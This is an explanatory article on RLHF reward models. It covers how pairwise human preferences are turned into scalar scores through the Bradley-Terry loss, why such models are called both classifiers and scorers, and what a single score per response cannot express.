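# Are reward models trained on pairwise preferences classifiers or language-model scorers?

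## What is a reward model, and why is it called both a classifier and a scorer?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number to a response given its prompt. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods for training a language model to write the kind of responses people prefer. This training involves far more responses than anyone could pay people to read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the other responses. Papers from the AI company Anthropic call this a "preference model".

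A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer. Some engineers and researchers call it a classifier, others call it a language model that gives scores, and both descriptions often appear on the same page. Both descriptions come partly from how the model works and partly from the software people use to build it.

### From human comparisons to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.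 In each pair, the higher-ranked answer is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model gives that response a numerical score, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the model they had trained on demonstrations. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimisation, which occurs when raising the learned reward further makes responses worse by the standard the reward is meant to measure.

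The reward model usually stays fixed throughout this stage. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as a frozen function that maps a prompt and a response to one real number. Running the reward model takes less compute than running the policy, because it scores a finished response in a single pass, while the policy generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

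*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its comparisons. Crowdworkers talked with a language model in a chat window and, at each of the model's turns, picked one of two possible responses to continue with. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Workers could also record how strongly they preferred their pick, but Anthropic used these ratings only to discard the comparisons with the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally.

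The reward model therefore receives only a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which one the annotator preferred. The mark doesn't show whether either response was good. An annotator who picked the less bad of two useless answers left the same kind of record as one who picked the better of two excellent answers. The marks are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model of these data has to allow for people judging the same pair differently.

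### From text to one number

An ordinary language model turns text into tokens and computes a vector (a long list of numbers) called the hidden representation at each token. A final layer, the unembedding layer, converts this vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers become the probabilities of the next token. The Anthropic models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had a vocabulary of 2¹⁶ tokens, so their final layer returned 65,536 numbers at each position.

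A reward model outputs a single number. To build one, Ouyang and colleagues took a GPT-3 model they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, removed the unembedding layer, and trained the rest to output that number. Their largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but they used a reward model with 6 billion because it saved computation and because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

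The standard design has changed little since. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, prints it as a short program that does the following:

1. It takes the prompt and the response as one sequence of tokens.
2. It runs the sequence through the backbone, which is the pretrained language model without its output layer, and gets a hidden representation at every token.
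3. It keeps only the hidden representation at the last real token, skipping the padding that makes sequences in a batch equally long.
4. It passes that vector to the scalar head, a linear layer that multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results.

The sum is the reward. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, expresses this as R(x, y) = W · h, where x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden representation at the final token, and W is the weights of the head.

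The last token's vector is the natural one to score because these backbones process text from left to right. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so only the last one depends on the whole response. Backbones that process text in both directions allow other choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a special summary token as the usual choice, and some builders average the vectors of all tokens.

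If the hidden representation has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,096 weights, while the backbone has billions. Training usually adjusts both, so the newly added head makes up only a small share of the weights that change.

The model scores each response separately, which matters a good deal for the naming question. During training, it runs once on the chosen response and once on the rejected one, and the two scores are combined only in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. After training, it can score a response without a second one, and a response gets the same score whatever it is compared with.

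### The Bradley-Terry loss

Human annotators supply comparisons, and the model produces single scores. The link between them is older than language models. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed that each item in a set of comparisons has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

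P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model is thus the assumption that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores, through the logistic function. For a labelled pair, the relevant difference is the score gap, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the annotator actually did:

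loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer A. If the annotator does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator prefers B, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that the annotator prefers A | Loss if the annotator prefers A | Loss if the annotator prefers B |
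|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the loss gradient for each score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, that is 0.27 if the annotator chose the higher-scored response and 0.73 if not. Pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly therefore have almost no effect. If many annotators judge the same pair and 73% of them prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

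The unit of the scale has a meaning. Ouyang and colleagues write that the difference in rewards represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other. Anthropic's researchers converted such differences into Elo points, the units of chess ratings, at about 174 points per unit of reward. Doubling all the scores would therefore change the predictions, raising the probability that a labeler prefers a response that was one unit ahead from 73% to 88%.

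### Why zero is not a pass mark

Adding the same constant to both scores, however, doesn't change the prediction or the loss. If we add 100 to both scores in the example, they become 101.2 and 100.2. If we subtract 5 instead, they become −3.8 and −4.8. The difference is still 1 in each case, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss is still 0.31. The training data gives no reason to prefer one of these versions over another.

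The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. If you added 5 to a trained reward model's score for every answer to a question about cooking and subtracted 5 for every answer to a question about tax, the scores would fit the annotators' choices exactly as well as before. In practice one network computes all the scores, so shifts that large are unlikely. But the comparisons don't determine whether a response that scores 2 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 1 on another, or which score separates good responses from bad ones.

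Developers who want a fixed zero have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model by a constant so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0. A positive reward for InstructGPT therefore meant that a response scored above the demonstrations' average, which is a fairly demanding standard and not a line between acceptable and unacceptable. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the manual page for a widely used open-source training tool, calls the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" because it doesn't fix a zero. The tool offers an optional loss term, with a recommended weight of 0.01, that pulls rewards towards zero. With that term, zero lies somewhere in the middle of the responses in the training set. In both cases, the sign of a reward depends on a convention and doesn't show whether a response is good or bad.

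### Where the two names come from

Much of the classifier vocabulary comes from software. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a class for "sequence classification", which puts a linear layer on top of a backbone and returns one number per label. A spam filter could use it with two labels. A reward model needs the same parts but only one output, so Hugging Face's reward trainer loads the backbone through this class and sets the number of labels to 1. Lambert describes this as the most common way to implement a reward model. The class is still called a sequence classifier, even though a model with one label has no categories to choose between.

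Calling a reward model a classifier has confused people. In the forum thread *Training RewardTrainer*, a user asked whether the number of labels should be one, since each response needs a single score, or two, the library default that the example code had kept. The term also appears on the pages where people publish their models. The page for narinzar's *reward-model-from-scratch* lists the task as "Reward modeling / text classification" and then describes a scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss. The page for chargoddard's *gpt2-small-hh-rlhf* calls the model a "classifier" trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, a public collection of human comparisons.

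Hugging Face also adds to the confusion by calling its trainer "outcome-supervised" in its manual. Lambert uses that term for models that predict whether an answer is correct, but the loss given on the same manual page is the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't require knowing whether an answer is correct.

Research papers use the word "classifier" for a different reason. They need to distinguish models that return only a number from generative reward models, which give their judgement as text or as the probability of a verdict word. Papers usually call the first kind "discriminative", and often "classifiers" as well. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write that discriminative models "treat reward modeling as a classification task" using a linear head. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, divides the models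 it tests into sequence classifiers and generative models, and its sequence classifiers only assign a score to each response. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) adds a category for implicit reward models, which have no scalar head and compute a reward from the probabilities that a language model gives to a response.

Other papers avoid the word "classifier" or use it more narrowly. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses the term "scalar reward models". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define a discriminative reward model as one that outputs only scalar values. They reserve "binary classifiers" for models that learn from labels marking each answer right or wrong, and they treat Bradley-Terry training as a separate method. Theirs is the clearest usage among these papers. Two others mix the terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic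 AI* describes a "scalar regression head" under the heading "Classification Head on LLM", and *Reward Auditor* describes a "standard text sequence classifier" that assigns a scalar score.

Even Lambert's textbook describes the output in both ways. His table of reward model types lists it as a quality score for the whole response, but earlier in the same chapter he writes that reward models output the probability that an input is of high quality. Taken literally, the probability description is wrong for a Bradley-Terry model. The logistic function converts the example's score of 1.2 to 77%, which looks like a probability, but adding the constant of 100 to every score raises that figure to practically 100% without changing any predicted preference. Training constrains only the probability computed from the difference between two scores.

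### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate what the model is built from, what it is trained to do, and how people use its output.

The formula in *Reward Auditor*, which calls the model a classifier, and the program in Lambert's book, which returns a reward, describe the same object, a language model whose word-predicting layer is replaced by a linear layer with one output. Many text classifiers also consist of a language model and a linear layer, so a model can be both a classifier and built on a language model. The parts alone do not show which kind of model it is. Lambert's outcome reward models, for example, have a linear head of the same shape but learn from labels of correct and incorrect.

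The strongest reason to call a reward model a classifier is its training task. Each comparison has a label with two possible values, the model produces a probability for that label, and Ouyang and colleagues call the objective a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. But the label applies to a pair of responses. The model gives each individual response a score with no fixed zero, and it takes a further argument to show that a model that classifies pairs also classifies individual responses. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper from Anthropic, distinguishes binary discrimination, such as judging whether a piece of code is correct, from ranked preference modelling, such as judging how popular an answer on a question-and-answer site will be.

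A reward model's score can be used in different ways. Liu and colleagues survey reward models that pick the best answer when a system is in use, filter machine-written training data, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it needs only the order of the scores for one prompt. Anthropic's researchers did this while collecting data, most often with 16 responses, and adding a constant to all 16 scores would not have changed which response they kept. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences, because a response that scores 3 points above its rivals changes the policy more than one that scores 0.1 above them. A filter that keeps every response with a reward above zero uses the model as a classifier of single responses. Adding a constant to every score can change which responses the filter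 keeps, and Bradley-Terry training does not determine that constant.

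## Is Bradley-Terry training the same as teaching a model to tell good responses from bad?

Bradley-Terry training is generally not the same as teaching a model to tell good responses from bad. It fits the outcomes of comparisons, and a response can lose most of its comparisons either because it is bad or because it was compared with excellent ones. A model trained on the same data to label single responses good or bad cannot distinguish these two cases. The two methods still produce the same ordering under some ways of collecting comparisons, and the same scores under one.

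### A classifier of ordered pairs

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through the logistic function σ to get a probability. Suppose we keep a reward model's backbone fixed and train only the scalar head, so that the reward is W · h. The score gap is then

W · h(chosen) − W · h(rejected) = W · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

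and the loss is −log σ(W · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))). This is exactly the loss of a logistic regression whose input is the difference between the two hidden representations.

In a simplified example, the hidden representation has only two entries, one for accuracy and one for length, and the head's weights are 4 and 1. Response A has the entries 0.8 and 0.3, and response B has 0.5 and 0.6. Scored separately, A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.6, a difference of 0.9. Subtracting B's entries from A's first gives 0.3 and −0.3, and applying the head's weights gives 1.2 − 0.3, which is again 0.9. Either way, the model predicts a 71% chance that an annotator prefers A.

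Anything the two responses share cancels in the subtraction. If a third entry recorded only the topic of the prompt, its difference would be zero in every pair, and training would never change its weight. So comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the connection with logistic regression back to work by Springall in 1973, which predicted a competitor's strength from a weighted sum of its features. Reward models need features because each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate strength for it. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots, could estimate a separate strength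 for each model because it had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A reward model instead has to score a new response by what it has in common with responses in the training data.

When training also adjusts the backbone, the features change along with the weights, but the model is still a classifier of ordered pairs. It is a restricted classifier because it must score each response separately. An unrestricted one could read both responses together and return a probability directly. Sun and colleagues point out that this design gives no reward for a single response, and that swapping the two responses need not turn a prediction of 73% into one of 27%. Subtracting two scores avoids both problems, but it also makes the predictions depend on one another. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, so predictions of 73% for the first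 two pairs imply 88% for A over C. The unrestricted classifier could predict 60% for A over C, or even that C usually beats A, a cycle that no set of scores can produce.

### How much each pair changes the model

Write Δ for the score gap. The loss is −log σ(Δ), which equals log(1 + e^(−Δ)), and its derivative with respect to Δ is

−e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −(1 − σ(Δ)).

To get the gradient for the head's weights, we multiply this by the difference between the hidden representations. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so one training step on one pair changes W by

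learning rate × (1 − σ(Δ)) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

The middle factor falls from 0.5 when the two scores are equal to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 5 therefore changes the weights about 75 times less than a tied pair whose representations differ by the same amount. A pair of nearly identical responses also has little effect, because the last factor is close to zero.

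Surprising labels have a large effect. If the model scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the factor that scales the update is 0.95, 20 times what it would have been had the annotator agreed with the model. One such label therefore cancels 20 labels that agree with the model. With repeated judgements of one pair, the gap settles at 3 when about one label in 21 goes to the lower-scored response. If every annotator picks the same response, the gap keeps growing, more and more slowly, until training stops.

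### Why the opponents matter

A simpler way to use the same data is to ignore the pairing and train a pointwise classifier, which labels each response good or bad without seeing the response it was compared with. In the training set, every chosen response has the label 1 and every rejected response has the label 0. The classifier learns p, the probability that a response wins its comparison. The logit of p, log(p / (1 − p)), can then serve as a reward.

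Suppose four responses to one prompt have true scores A = 2, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −1. Annotators behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but they compare only neighbours (A with B, B with C, and C with D), 100 times each. The better response in each pair wins about 73 of the 100 comparisons.

| Response | True score | Comparisons won | Share won | Pointwise logit | Bradley-Terry score |
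|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 73 of 100 | 73% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 27 + 73 = 100 of 200 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 27 + 73 = 100 of 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 27 of 100 | 27% | −1 | −1 |

B and C each win half their comparisons, so the pointwise classifier gives both a logit of 0, even though B beats C 73% of the time. The classifier's training data don't show that half of B's comparisons were against the best response and half of C's were against the worst. Unequal numbers of comparisons can make the result worse. If annotators had compared A with B 300 times and kept the other counts the same, B would have won 38% of its comparisons, and the classifier would have ranked C above B.

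Bradley-Terry training recovers the steps of 1 in both cases (the table fixes the free constant so that the scores match the true ones). To see why, give each response its own score and take the derivative of the total loss with respect to r(i). Each comparison that i won against some j contributes σ(r(i) − r(j)) − 1, and each comparison that i lost contributes σ(r(i) − r(j)). If N(i, j) is the number of comparisons between i and j, these add up to

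Σⱼ N(i, j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) − (comparisons won by i).

The sum on the left is the number of wins the model predicts for i. The derivative is zero at the minimum, so the fitted scores have to make predicted wins equal observed wins for every response. The true scores meet this condition. For example, they predict 27 wins for B against A and 73 against C, which add up to the 100 that B won. The pointwise logits don't meet it, because they tie B with C and so predict 27 + 50 = 77 wins for B.

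The same condition implies that the two methods order the responses identically when annotators compare every pair equally often, whether or not the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose i has a higher fitted score than k. Then i has a higher predicted chance than k of beating any third response, and a predicted chance above 50% of beating k. So i has more predicted wins than k and, by that condition, more observed wins. Since both took part in the same number of comparisons, i also has the larger share of wins and therefore the higher pointwise logit.

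The spacing can still differ. If annotators in the example compared all six pairs equally often, the pointwise logits would be 1.77, 0.52, −0.52 and −1.77. The steps between them would be 1.25, 1.04 and 1.25, while the true steps are all 1.

Real datasets seldom compare one response many times, but how developers choose the pairs matters in the same way. If they draw both responses to a prompt from the same model, every response to that prompt is compared against the same pool of possible alternatives. Its chance of winning then rises with its true score, so the two methods have the same target ranking. A dataset that compares a strong model's answers only with each other, and does the same for a weak model's, is more like the chain of neighbours, because a poor answer from the weak group can win as often as an excellent one from the strong group.

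Even with a shared pool, "good" for the pointwise classifier means "likely to be picked over the alternatives", because every comparison labels one answer 1 and the other 0, even when both are useless. A logit above zero therefore doesn't show that an answer meets an absolute standard of quality, and neither does a positive Bradley-Terry score.

### When the score is a classifier's logit

The annotators in the examples so far have followed the Bradley-Terry model, but real annotators may not. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data and make no assumption about how people choose. They define a preference distribution, which gives the probability that the first of two responses to a prompt is the chosen one, given that the data contain a comparison between them.

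They then prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a weighted average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Each divergence compares the true preference probability for a pair with the model's prediction, and its weight is how often that pair occurs. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the preferences in the data. That model matches the preferences exactly if some set of scores can reproduce them, and only approximates them if none can, as with cyclic preferences.

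Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data by distorting a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry approximation the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the model trained on the distorted data came about as close to the expected scores as one trained on the undistorted data. But its predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the other model. More data improves the scores but doesn't remove all of the error in the probabilities.

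The same paper identifies a case in which Bradley-Terry training and pointwise classification have the same target. Let p+(y) be the probability of drawing response y as the chosen response to a given prompt, and p−(y) the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. Suppose the two draws are independent. Then a comparison in which y beats y′ occurs with probability p+(y) p−(y′), and the reverse outcome occurs with probability p+(y′) p−(y). Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives

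log(p+(y) / p−(y)) − log(p+(y′) / p−(y′)).

The log odds of a preference are thus a difference between two scores, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, and the score of a response is log(p+/p−). A pointwise classifier trained on the same data, which contain as many chosen responses as rejected ones, estimates the probability that a response y came from the chosen group. That probability is p+(y) / (p+(y) + p−(y)), and its logit is also log(p+/p−).

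For example, suppose one response makes up 6% of the chosen draws and 2% of the rejected draws, and another makes up 3% of each. The first response scores log 3, or about 1.1, and the second scores 0. The model predicts that the first beats the second 75% of the time, and the classifier gives the first a 75% chance of being a chosen response.

Developers can create this situation deliberately. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of synthetic data in which one generator writes the good responses and another writes the bad ones. A reward model trained on such data does learn to separate two groups of texts. It will also give higher scores for any incidental feature that distinguishes the good generator's writing from the other's, such as frequent headings.

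Ordinary annotation doesn't produce independent draws, because whether a response is chosen depends on the response it's compared with. In the four-response example, a chosen A always comes with a rejected B. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be the wrong one for the data in another such case, when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

But dependent draws don't rule out the Bradley-Terry model. The paper proves that whenever scores can reproduce a preference distribution exactly, some independent pair of sources would have produced the same preferences. Bradley-Terry training gives the scores for those hypothetical sources. The pointwise classifier instead fits the actual chosen and rejected groups, so its steps were 1.25 and 1.04 even when annotators compared all six pairs equally often.

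### Which comparisons make the scores learnable

These results apply to training with unlimited data. Pukdee and colleagues show that with a finite dataset, accuracy also depends on two quantities they call margin and connectivity.

The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two responses. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin, so widely separated responses are easier to rank. The researchers tested this on 16 synthetic items with two sets of true scores that ranked the items in the same order, one spaced more evenly than the other. Models trained on the more evenly spaced set were more accurate, especially with few comparisons.

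Connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the training data determine the scores of the responses on which the model will be used. It is low if two scoring functions make almost the same predictions for the training pairs but disagree about those responses. In the four-response example, removing the comparisons between B and C would reduce connectivity to zero, because we could then raise the scores of A and B together by any amount without changing the predictions for the remaining pairs. With a fixed number of comparisons, spreading them evenly over all six pairs gives about 3.4 times the connectivity of comparing only neighbours in the chain. The paper's upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

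Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the true rewards, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their bound on the error gets worse when a preference probability is close to 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. When two responses are far apart in reward, their order is easy to learn but the size of the gap is hard to learn. A preference of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 6.9 and one of 99.99% to a gap of 9.2, and it takes thousands of comparisons to distinguish the two.

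Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. For each of four preference datasets, they trained a linear head on 10,000 pairs, using fixed vectors from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all the heads on the same held-out comparisons from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction following. They had first relabelled these comparisons with another reward model. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

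| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but still does better than the two datasets with a large share of safety comparisons, which fits the theory that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it does best, though it is also tested on its own kind of data. The evidence is thin. There are only four datasets, and the helpful-harmless data have nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. The margins in the table also come from the trained models, because nobody knows the true scores.

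### Does the pointwise classifier do worse in practice?

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR 2025), Sun and colleagues found that discarding the opponents often helps, although the four-response example suggests that it should hurt.

The case for the pointwise classifier rests on order consistency. A learned reward is order consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward. This is enough for best-of-n sampling, which only requires finding the highest-scoring response, so the exact preference probabilities don't matter. Bradley-Terry training aims for correct probabilities, which may be a harder goal than best-of-n sampling requires. Whether the right order is also enough for reinforcement learning is a separate question.

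A pointwise classifier can also achieve order consistency. If it labels the chosen response good and the rejected response bad, it has ranked them correctly, so the share of misranked pairs can't exceed the sum of its error rates on chosen and rejected responses. However, it can also rank a pair correctly while mislabeling one of the responses. For example, two excellent responses with logits of 3 and 2 may be in the right order, but the classifier still incurs a loss for labeling the rejected one good.

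Sun and colleagues tested both methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, all open models, and a fine-tuned version of each to write responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. They simulated annotators using existing reward models, whose scores they treated as correct. They then added noise to the judgements, so that a simulated annotator was more likely to err on a pair with similar scores.

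The researchers tested reward models that were small networks or sets of decision trees on top of frozen embeddings, which are fixed vectors computed by a language model. For each test prompt, each reward model picked the response it rated highest out of 500, and the researchers measured how much that pick improved the score under the true standard.

In the main comparison, pointwise classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, and they kept their lead as the number of annotations rose from 5,000 to 40,000. In tests with 5% to 38% of labels wrong, Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose.

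Human data probably fall on the noisy side of that line. If every pair had one right answer and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors all erred independently at the same rate, their 73% agreement would imply that about 16% of their labels were wrong. Labelers also disagree because their tastes differ, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The noise in these experiments followed the logistic function, so the simulated annotators obeyed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how the two methods behave with limited data and small models, not from annotators who violate Bradley-Terry's assumptions. It may not carry over to the usual practice of training the whole backbone. The standard setup also drew both responses from the same model for the same prompt. Every response to a prompt was therefore compared with responses from the same pool, so the experiments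 didn't test the situation in which the pointwise classifier confuses B with C.

The researchers also tried comparing answers to different prompts. Neither loss requires the prompts to match, and random pairs from the whole dataset tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. Training on these comparisons produced better reward models than training on same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and it shrank when they were the best and worst of ten. However, the annotators were simulated, and a simulated annotator can easily compare a recipe with an answer about tax because it has a score for each, while people may find the comparison close to meaningless. If the reward models standing in for people were also trained on same-prompt comparisons, their training data didn't determine how answers to different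 prompts compare.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an earlier Anthropic paper, compared preference modelling with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce good examples. On ranked data, where responses differ by degrees, preference modelling did much better than imitation and often gained more from larger models. On binary tasks, such as separating correct code from incorrect code, the two did about equally well. Preference modelling used a pairwise loss on both kinds of task, so the difference came from what the labels described, not from the loss. A ranking includes the order of middling answers, which imitation learning leaves out when it trains only on the best ones.

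The same paper found that binary labels can help prepare a model to learn rankings. Before fine-tuning their models on a small set of human preferences, the researchers trained them on a much larger body of public data, a stage they called preference model pretraining. They compared keeping these data as ranked pairs with splitting the pairs into separate good and bad examples, and the binary version transferred better to fine-tuning on human preferences.

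### Comparisons against ratings

Training the pointwise classifier on preference pairs means inventing labels, since an annotator who picks one response hasn't said that the other is bad. Developers can avoid this by asking annotators to rate each response directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses, which allowed a fair comparison of the two. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. They also said which response in a pair was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better).

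The comparisons and ratings mostly agreed, and strength of preference had a 0.90 correlation with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences too fine for the rating scale. Only the ratings showed whether both responses were good or both were poor.

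The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating. The regular Bradley-Terry model used only the direction of each preference, and two variants also used its strength, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. The margin version uses the loss −log σ(Δ − m). With this loss, a "much better" pair (m = 3) with a gap of 3 has a gradient factor of 0.5, compared with 0.05 under the regular loss, so it keeps changing the model. The scaled version multiplies the regular loss by m, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the data.

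| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. Regression and the scaled Bradley-Terry model differed by 0.3 points, which supports this, although the result comes from one base model and one carefully filtered dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Combining the methods worked better than either alone, and a further adjustment to the weights raised the score to 94.1.

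They also trained the freer kind of pair classifier, which reads both responses together and names the better one. Trained only on the preference labels, it scored 90.0, below every model that scores responses separately. They suspect that its task is harder because it implicitly has to judge each response and then compare the judgements. On this dataset, scoring each response separately did not hurt performance.

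RewardBench tests only how a model orders two responses, but regression and Bradley-Terry models differ more in what a single score means. The regression model's predictions usually fall between 0 (unhelpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). The best Bradley-Terry model scored the RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.65, and Wang and colleagues warn that these scores are meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. They recommend the regression model for filtering training data, because a developer can discard everything rated below 3. With the Bradley-Terry model, a developer can only keep the best of, say, ten responses to the same prompt.

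## What can a single score not express?

A single score per response can rank responses and set the distances between them. It can't express cyclic preferences, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also doesn't show whether two responses tie because annotators see no difference or because they disagree sharply. A larger backbone doesn't remove these limits, because the scalar head still reduces the hidden representation of each response to one number before any comparison.

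### Preferences that run in a circle

If annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, no three scores can represent all three preferences. With 100 comparisons per pair, each response wins 70 against one of the others and 30 against the other, which is half of its 200 comparisons. The best Bradley-Terry fit makes each response's predicted total wins equal its observed total, so it gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

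The average loss is then −log 0.5, or 0.693. A model that could predict 70% for each pair would reach −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.611, and more data doesn't close this gap.

The same problem appears in a milder form when there is a clear ranking. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses correctly, but it predicts about 60% for the first two pairs and 70% for A over C, so the most evenly split pair is predicted to be the most one-sided.

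### How often do cycles occur?

Most preference datasets can't be used to check whether people's preferences form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Detecting a cycle takes three comparisons among the same three responses, and a typical dataset uses each response only once. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank whole sets of answers, which rules out cycles within one contractor's labels.

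The best evidence from human votes compares chatbots rather than single responses. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) used Chatbot Arena votes to find triples in which one chatbot beat a second in most of their comparisons and the second beat a third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77.29% of the triples. The other 23% aren't all cycles, because a pair with few votes can easily have the wrong majority. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) fitted two numbers per chatbot and found signs of possible cycles in the Chatbot Arena data. It found fewer in votes from its own platform, which collects votes inside real apps.

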